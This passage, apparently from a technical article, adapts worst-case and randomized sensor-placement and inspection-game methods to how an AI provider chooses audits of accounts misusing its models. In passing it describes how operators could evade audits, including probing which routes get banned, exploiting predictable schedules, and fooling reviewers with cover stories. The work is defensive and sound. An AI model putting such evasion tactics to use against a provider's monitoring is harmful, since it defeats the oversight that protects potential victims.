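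Displacement between routes that the provider can audit always works against diminishing returns, but overlap between campaigns may outweigh it. Suppose a share o of campaigns use routes x and y at the same time, so that auditing either one stops them. The rest use one route each, split evenly between the two. When the provider audits their route, a share d of them move to the other, and the audit stops those that stay. Auditing both routes stops every campaign. The share that one audit stops is:

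o + (1 − o)(1 − d) / 2

Returns diminish if the first audit stops at least half of the campaigns, which requires d to be at most o/(1 − o). If 20% of campaigns use both routes (o), up to a quarter of the others can switch routes (d) before returns start to increase. Out of 100 campaigns, the first audit stops 56 and the second stops 44 more if d is 10%, but the first stops 40 and the second stops 60 if d is 50%. A provider can estimate o from campaigns it has already investigated, but to estimate d it has to find out where banned operators went.

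## Selecting audits against operators who adapt

A provider that can't predict where banned operators will go can choose audits that work acceptably well wherever the operators go. Rules for selecting audits this way require a complete list of what operators might do, but not the probability of each campaign. They usually avert less harm than CELF when operators don't react.

### Scoring by the worst campaign

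Krause, McMahan and colleagues, in *Sensor Placement for Outbreak Detection in Computer Security*, consider an attacker who knows where the sensors are and picks the outbreak they handle worst. If Rᵢ(A) is the harm that selection A averts in scenario i, the score against this attacker is:

R_adv(A) = the smallest Rᵢ(A) among all scenarios i

The formula contains no probabilities, so operators can't make it wrong by reacting to the selection, as long as they choose campaigns on the list. The average harm averted per campaign is at least the smallest Rᵢ(A), however operators divide themselves among the listed campaigns. If an operator could run the same phishing campaign through two routes, the table needs a row for each route.

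The earlier example with four units and three campaigns shows how this changes the choice. Auditing A takes six hours and averts 60 harmful requests in every campaign. The other three units each help in only one campaign. Auditing B takes two hours and averts 80 requests in campaign 1. Auditing C takes two hours and averts 70 in campaign 2. Auditing D takes one hour and averts 40 in campaign 3.

With six hours, B, C and D are the best choice on average, but they avert only 40 requests in campaign 3, which an operator who knew the selection would run. A averts 60 requests whichever campaign the operator runs, so it has the higher worst-case score.

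This score can work poorly when campaigns differ in size. Suppose the list includes a spam campaign that would harm 10 people and an extortion campaign that would harm 1,000. No selection can avert more than 10 harms in the spam campaign, so the worst-case score never exceeds 10. Once the audits avert 10 harms in both campaigns, averting more of the extortion doesn't raise the score. A provider can fix this by scoring each campaign as 1,000 minus the harm that remains, so that the spam campaign starts at 990 and the extortion campaign at 0. This adds a fixed number to each campaign's score and doesn't affect diminishing returns.

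### How SATURATE reaches a target in every campaign

Greedy selection can do arbitrarily badly on the worst-case score. Suppose there are two campaigns and time for two audits. Auditing account E would avert 1 harm in each campaign, auditing F would avert 100 in campaign 1, and auditing G would avert 100 in campaign 2. Greedy selection takes E first, because F and G each leave one campaign untouched and so score 0 individually. Adding F or G then leaves the score at 1, while F and G together would have scored 100. If F and G each averted a million harms instead of 100, greedy selection would achieve a millionth of the best score.

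Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best worst-case score with the same budget. Suppose a campaign counts as 1 if the audits detect it and 0 otherwise. With a budget of ten audits, the best worst-case score is 1 if some set of ten would detect every campaign, and 0 otherwise. An algorithm that always achieved even 1% of the best score would have to find such a set whenever one existed. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard.

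SATURATE, the algorithm that Krause, McMahan and colleagues introduced in *Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives*, avoids this obstacle by using a larger budget. It starts with a target c, such as 60 averted requests in every campaign, and caps each campaign's score at c. It then averages the capped scores over the m campaigns:

average capped score = (1/m) × Σᵢ min(Rᵢ(A), c)

The average equals c only when every campaign has reached the target. Averting more harm in a campaign already at the target adds nothing, so the program can raise the average only by averting harm in the others. Capping and averaging both keep monotone submodular scores monotone and submodular, so the program can add units greedily until the average reaches c. Capping can break adaptive submodularity, as mentioned earlier, but SATURATE makes its whole selection in advance.

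It then searches for the highest target it can cover with at most α times the original budget. If a target takes more than that, it tries a lower one, and otherwise it tries a higher one. Each round halves the range of possible targets, so the search takes only a few dozen rounds even if there are billions of them.

The multiple α comes from the same argument as the guarantee for ordinary greedy selection, in which each step closes at least a fixed share of the remaining gap. When harm comes in whole numbers, a total gap smaller than one must be zero, so the program reaches the target after a limited number of steps. A sharper version of this argument gives:

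α = 1 + ln(the largest total harm that one unit averts over all campaigns)

If each campaign counts as either detected or undetected, and auditing any one unit reveals at most 20 campaigns, α is about 4. A team that can do 40 audits is then guaranteed to do at least as well in its worst campaign as the best selection of ten audits. If auditing the most valuable unit averts a total of 20,000 harms, α is about 10.9. Krause and colleagues note that no fast algorithm can improve on this guarantee under reasonable assumptions from complexity theory.

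The four-unit example shows where the extra hours go. With a target of 60, D has the largest capped gain per hour, 40, so the program picks it first. It then picks B and C, which gain 30 each. Campaigns 1 and 2 have now reached the target, but campaign 3 is still at 40, and only A can raise it. The program therefore selects all four units, which take 11 hours, although A alone would have reached the target in six. If the program is limited to six hours, the highest target it can reach is 40, and it selects B, C and D. A person can see that A is better when there are only four units, but a provider with thousands of units has no guarantee that SATURATE, held to its original budget, will come close to the best selection.

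This score also doesn't account for audits that fail. If an operator can defeat one audit, for example with a cover story that deceives the reviewer, a team that relies on A averts nothing, whereas a team that audits B, C and D still averts at least 110 of its 190. Krause and colleagues handle such failures by adding a separate score for each set of sensors that might fail, and SATURATE then maximises the smallest of these scores. The number of scores grows quickly, since a thousand accounts give about 500,000 pairs of audits that could fail.

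For most providers, the greater difficulty is that any fixed selection scores 0 unless it covers every campaign on the list. If 50 campaigns have no accounts in common, a team that can audit only ten accounts will miss at least 40 campaigns, whichever accounts it selects. SATURATE can't help until the team has enough hours to audit at least one account from every campaign.

### Drawing the selection at random

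In the four-unit example, a team with only three hours has this problem because it can audit B and D or C and D, but not B and C, which together take four hours. An operator who knows the selection runs campaign 2 if the team audits B and D, or campaign 1 if it audits C and D, and the audits avert nothing.

Suppose the team instead draws its selection at random each day, and the operator knows the probabilities but not the result. The team audits B and D with probability 7/15, and C and D otherwise. The expected harm averted is then:

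- campaign 1: 7/15 × 80 ≈ 37.3
- campaign 2: 8/15 × 70 ≈ 37.3
- campaign 3: 40

The operator can't hold the team below 37.3 with any of these campaigns. But a clever operator can limit the team to 37.3, whether it audits B or C, by running campaign 1 with probability 7/15 and campaign 2 with probability 8/15.

Random selection also helps with the two interchangeable routes from the previous section, where auditing only one averted nothing. If the provider tosses a coin to decide which route to audit, it catches the operator half the time and averts 50 of the 100 harms on average.

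For larger problems, Krause, Roper and Golovin, in *Randomized Sensing in Adversarial Environments*, developed RSense. They designed it for sensor networks and for mobile sensors such as drones, and tested it on two real-world sensing problems. According to Bahamondes and Dahan (2024), in *Strategic Network Inspection with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities*, the method combines greedy selection with *multiplicative weights*, a standard way to learn a strategy for a game by playing it repeatedly. For audits, it would work as follows:

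1. Give every campaign the same weight.
2. Use greedy selection to choose audits for the weighted average of the campaigns' scores.
3. Reduce the weight of each campaign according to how much harm the selection averts in it, so that neglected campaigns count for more in the next round.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and keep every selection.
5. On the day, draw one of the stored selections at random.

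In the three-hour example, the program first picks B and D. This choice averts nothing in campaign 2, so that campaign's share of the weight grows until C and D become the better choice. The program then alternates between the two pairs, and over many rounds it picks B and D about 7/15 of the time.

When all audits cost the same, the guarantee is 63% of the worst-case expected score of the best random policy, minus a small error. Suppose the best policy has an expected score of at least v in every campaign. For any weighting of the campaigns, at least one of its selections must have a weighted average score of v or more, so greedy selection scores at least 63% of v in every round. With multiplicative weights, the average score over all rounds is at most slightly below this, even in the worst campaign. For 1,000 campaigns and scores between 0 and 1, the standard analysis shows that about 1,400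 rounds keep the error below 0.05. Each round is one greedy selection, so the computation is modest.

If audits differ in length, the program can run CELF in each round, but the guarantee falls to 42.9%. Either way, the method needs no extra review hours, unlike SATURATE, but its guarantee holds only on average. On any given day the draw may miss the campaign entirely, which matters more for an attack that does all its harm in one day than for a distillation campaign that continues for months.

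The method also keeps a weight for every possible campaign. This is practical for a few thousand campaigns, but an operator who can combine any five of 100 routes has about 75 million. Bahamondes and Dahan mention a later method for such opponents that guarantees about 40%.

### Bounding the detection rate in an inspection game

In *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks*, Dahan, Sela and Amin (2017) ask how many movable detectors a utility needs to find a given share of attacks on its pipes when the attackers know how it randomises the detectors' locations. A detector at each location monitors a known set of pipes. For a provider, the pipes correspond to routes that operators can use, such as resellers or proxy networks. The locations correspond to audits, each of which exposes misuse on one or more routes.

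Two numbers largely determine the result. A *set cover* is a group of audits that together monitor every route, and n* is the size of the smallest one. A *set packing* is a group of routes of which no single audit monitors more than one, and m* is the size of the largest. Each route in a packing needs its own audit, so m* can't exceed n*. If a provider can carry out b audits at a time, and b is smaller than n*, the share of attacks it detects when both sides play as well as they can lies between two limits:

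b / n* ≤ detection rate ≤ b / m* (or 100%, if that is lower)

Suppose 12 audits would cover every route, and operators can find ten routes such that no single audit covers more than one of them. A team with time for three audits a day can then detect between 25% and 30% of attacks.

To achieve the lower limit, the team can arrange the 12 audits in a circle, pick a random starting point each day and carry out three in a row. Each audit then has a 3/12, or 25%, chance of selection, and whatever route an operator uses, at least one audit monitors it. The upper limit holds because operators can choose at random among the ten separate routes, and three audits can then catch attacks on at most three of them, or 30%.

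Dahan and colleagues tested the method on 13 water networks, the largest with about 25,000 pipes, and set a target of detecting 75% of attacks. In six networks n* equalled m*, so the simple schedule was optimal. In the other seven, its detection rate was below the best possible by at most 1.7% to 6.7%, depending on the network. One network of 12,523 junctions had an n* of 361 and an m* of 352. The method needed 271 detectors to meet the target there, and any method would have needed at least 264. Finding covers and packings is hard in theory, but a standard solver took less than half a second on networks with fewer than 1,500 junctions and pipes, and about a minute on the largest.

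The simple schedule does worse when audits overlap in certain ways. Suppose there are three routes and three possible audits, each monitoring a different pair of routes. Any two audits cover all three routes, so a team that picks one of those two at random each day detects at least 50% of attacks. If it picks from all three audits instead, it monitors each route two-thirds of the time. Dahan and colleagues describe a procedure that starts from the simple schedule and adds combinations like these until no further improvement is possible, but the resulting schedule can be much longer and harder to run.

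They also found that a defender often doesn't need to know how many attacks to expect. If an attacker can attack fewer than m* components, the detection rate when both sides play optimally is the same for one attack as for many. In the example with ten separate routes, an operator who uses nine faces the same rate as an operator who uses one, because no single audit would catch attacks on two routes. A provider could therefore plan for a single attack. With more than m* attacks, at least one audit could catch more than one of them, which can make them easier to detect.

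The detection rate counts each attack separately, but a provider may be able to expose a whole campaign from one account. Suppose each of 12 audits monitors one route, and a team picks three audits at random. An operator who uses one route has a 25% chance of being caught. If the operator uses four routes, the expected share of routes caught is still 25%, but the chance that the team catches at least one is about 75%. A provider that can use one account to find the others therefore does better against large campaigns than the detection rate suggests. This also gives an operator who wants to stay hidden a reason to use few routes.

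The theorem also assumes that every audit succeeds and that all routes matter equally. If every audit has the same known chance of missing, the provider can scale the guarantee to match, so a 50% miss rate reduces the guaranteed 25% to 12.5%. The problem is harder if some audits miss more often than others. Bahamondes and Dahan studied this case for gas networks, aiming to minimise the number of undetected attacks. Their guarantee varies with the network and can disappear, because a percentage guarantee for detected attacks doesn't imply the same guarantee for undetected ones. The same problem arises with the harm that remains after placing water sensors.

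Dahan and colleagues suggest dividing routes of unequal importance into groups, such as high and low, and planning for each group separately. *Strategic Monitoring of Networked Systems with Heterogeneous Security Levels* (2023) instead builds differences in importance into the game. A provider would need one of these approaches, since a route used for biological weapons research should not receive the same protection as one used for spam.

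### What operators learn from bans

RSense and the inspection game both account for operators who know the policy, so a provider loses nothing if operators work out how often it audits each route. But the provider has to keep the day's draw secret until the operator has committed to a campaign. In the three-hour example, an operator who learns that the team has drawn B and D can run campaign 2 and reduce the harm averted from 37.3 to 0.

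Stored logs give the provider some protection against operators who adapt, because an operator who sends harmful requests on Monday can't withdraw them if the account is drawn for audit on Tuesday.

Bans show operators which routes the provider drew for audit. This doesn't help them predict the next draw if the provider makes a fresh one every day. But if it draws a watchlist once and keeps it for a month, the first bans may show operators which routes to avoid for the rest of the month. They could even open a cheap account on each route, misuse it and see which ones get banned.

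The circular schedule has the same weakness if the team continues around the circle instead of picking a new starting point each day. The team would complete all 12 audits in four days and be certain to reach every route, but an operator who recognised one day's audits could predict the next day's. With a new random start each day, a campaign that stays on one route for ten days has about a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of escaping every audit. That risk may be acceptable in exchange for an unpredictable schedule.

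A provider can also hide which accounts it drew by delaying bans and issuing them in batches, together with bans that came from classifiers. In the earlier phishing campaign, each day of delay means 100 more victims. Reviewers also have to audit the accounts that were drawn. If they regularly replace a dull account with one that looks more promising, the real audit probabilities will differ from the planned ones, and operators may find routes that the team almost never audits.

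All the methods depend on the list of campaigns and routes. They don't protect against a campaign that nobody listed, or against an operator who moves to another company's model. If no audit can detect a listed campaign, the worst-case score is 0 for every selection, so the score can't be used to tell good selections from bad ones. The provider should leave such a campaign out of the calculation and deal with it another way.

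Campaigns that audits can barely affect are more dangerous, because the policy can end up spending most of its time on them without anyone noticing. Suppose someone adds a fourth campaign to the four-unit example, also with 100 harmful requests, and the only audit that reveals it takes five hours and averts 10 of them. With six hours a day, the best random policy spends seven days out of eight on that audit, with D in the remaining hour. On the other day it audits B, C and D. The worst-case score is 8.75, and the average for the original three campaigns falls from 60 under A to about 20. CELF would give the new campaign very little weight if it were unlikely, but a worst-case rule gives it full weight regardless of its probability. A safety team therefore has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include, and that requires some of the guesswork about probabilities that these methods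 seemed to avoid.

### The cost on ordinary campaigns

Many operators never find out how a provider selects its audits, or don't care. Against them, protecting against the worst case wastes some of the budget. The table shows the average number of requests averted per campaign in the original example, first with all three campaigns equally likely and then with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%.

| Hours | Audits | Worst campaign | Average, equally likely | Average, campaign 1 at 80% |
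|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | B, C and D | 40 | 63.3 | 75 |
| 6 | A | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | B and D | 0 | 40 | 68 |
| 3 | Random draw | 37.3 | 38.2 | 37.6 |

When the campaigns are equally likely, protection lowers the average by only about 5% with either budget. When campaign 1 is much more common, it lowers the average by 20% with six hours and 45% with three. A provider with good evidence that one kind of campaign dominates therefore loses a lot by ignoring that evidence, unless the operators behind that campaign would switch to another kind.

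The worst-case methods may also overestimate how well operators respond. They assume an operator always picks the campaign in which audits prevent the least harm, but real operators want money or information, and switching campaigns takes time. Someone equipped for phishing may not switch to extortion just because the provider audits it less. The guarantee still holds for such an operator, but the provider may have sacrificed more than it needed to for that protection.

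Mixing the two approaches gives intermediate results. If the three-hour team audits B and D on a randomly chosen half of its days and uses the random draw on the others, it averts 52.8 requests on average when campaign 1 dominates, and 18.7 in the worst campaign. The team could also divide its hours by type of operator, using CELF to choose audits for copied jailbreaks and one-off fraud, based on what the provider knows about how often they occur, and a random draw for the routes used by organisations that have already moved to new accounts after a ban. If every unit on those routes has some chance of selection, the same draw can supply the random audits the provider needs to estimate how common these campaigns are.
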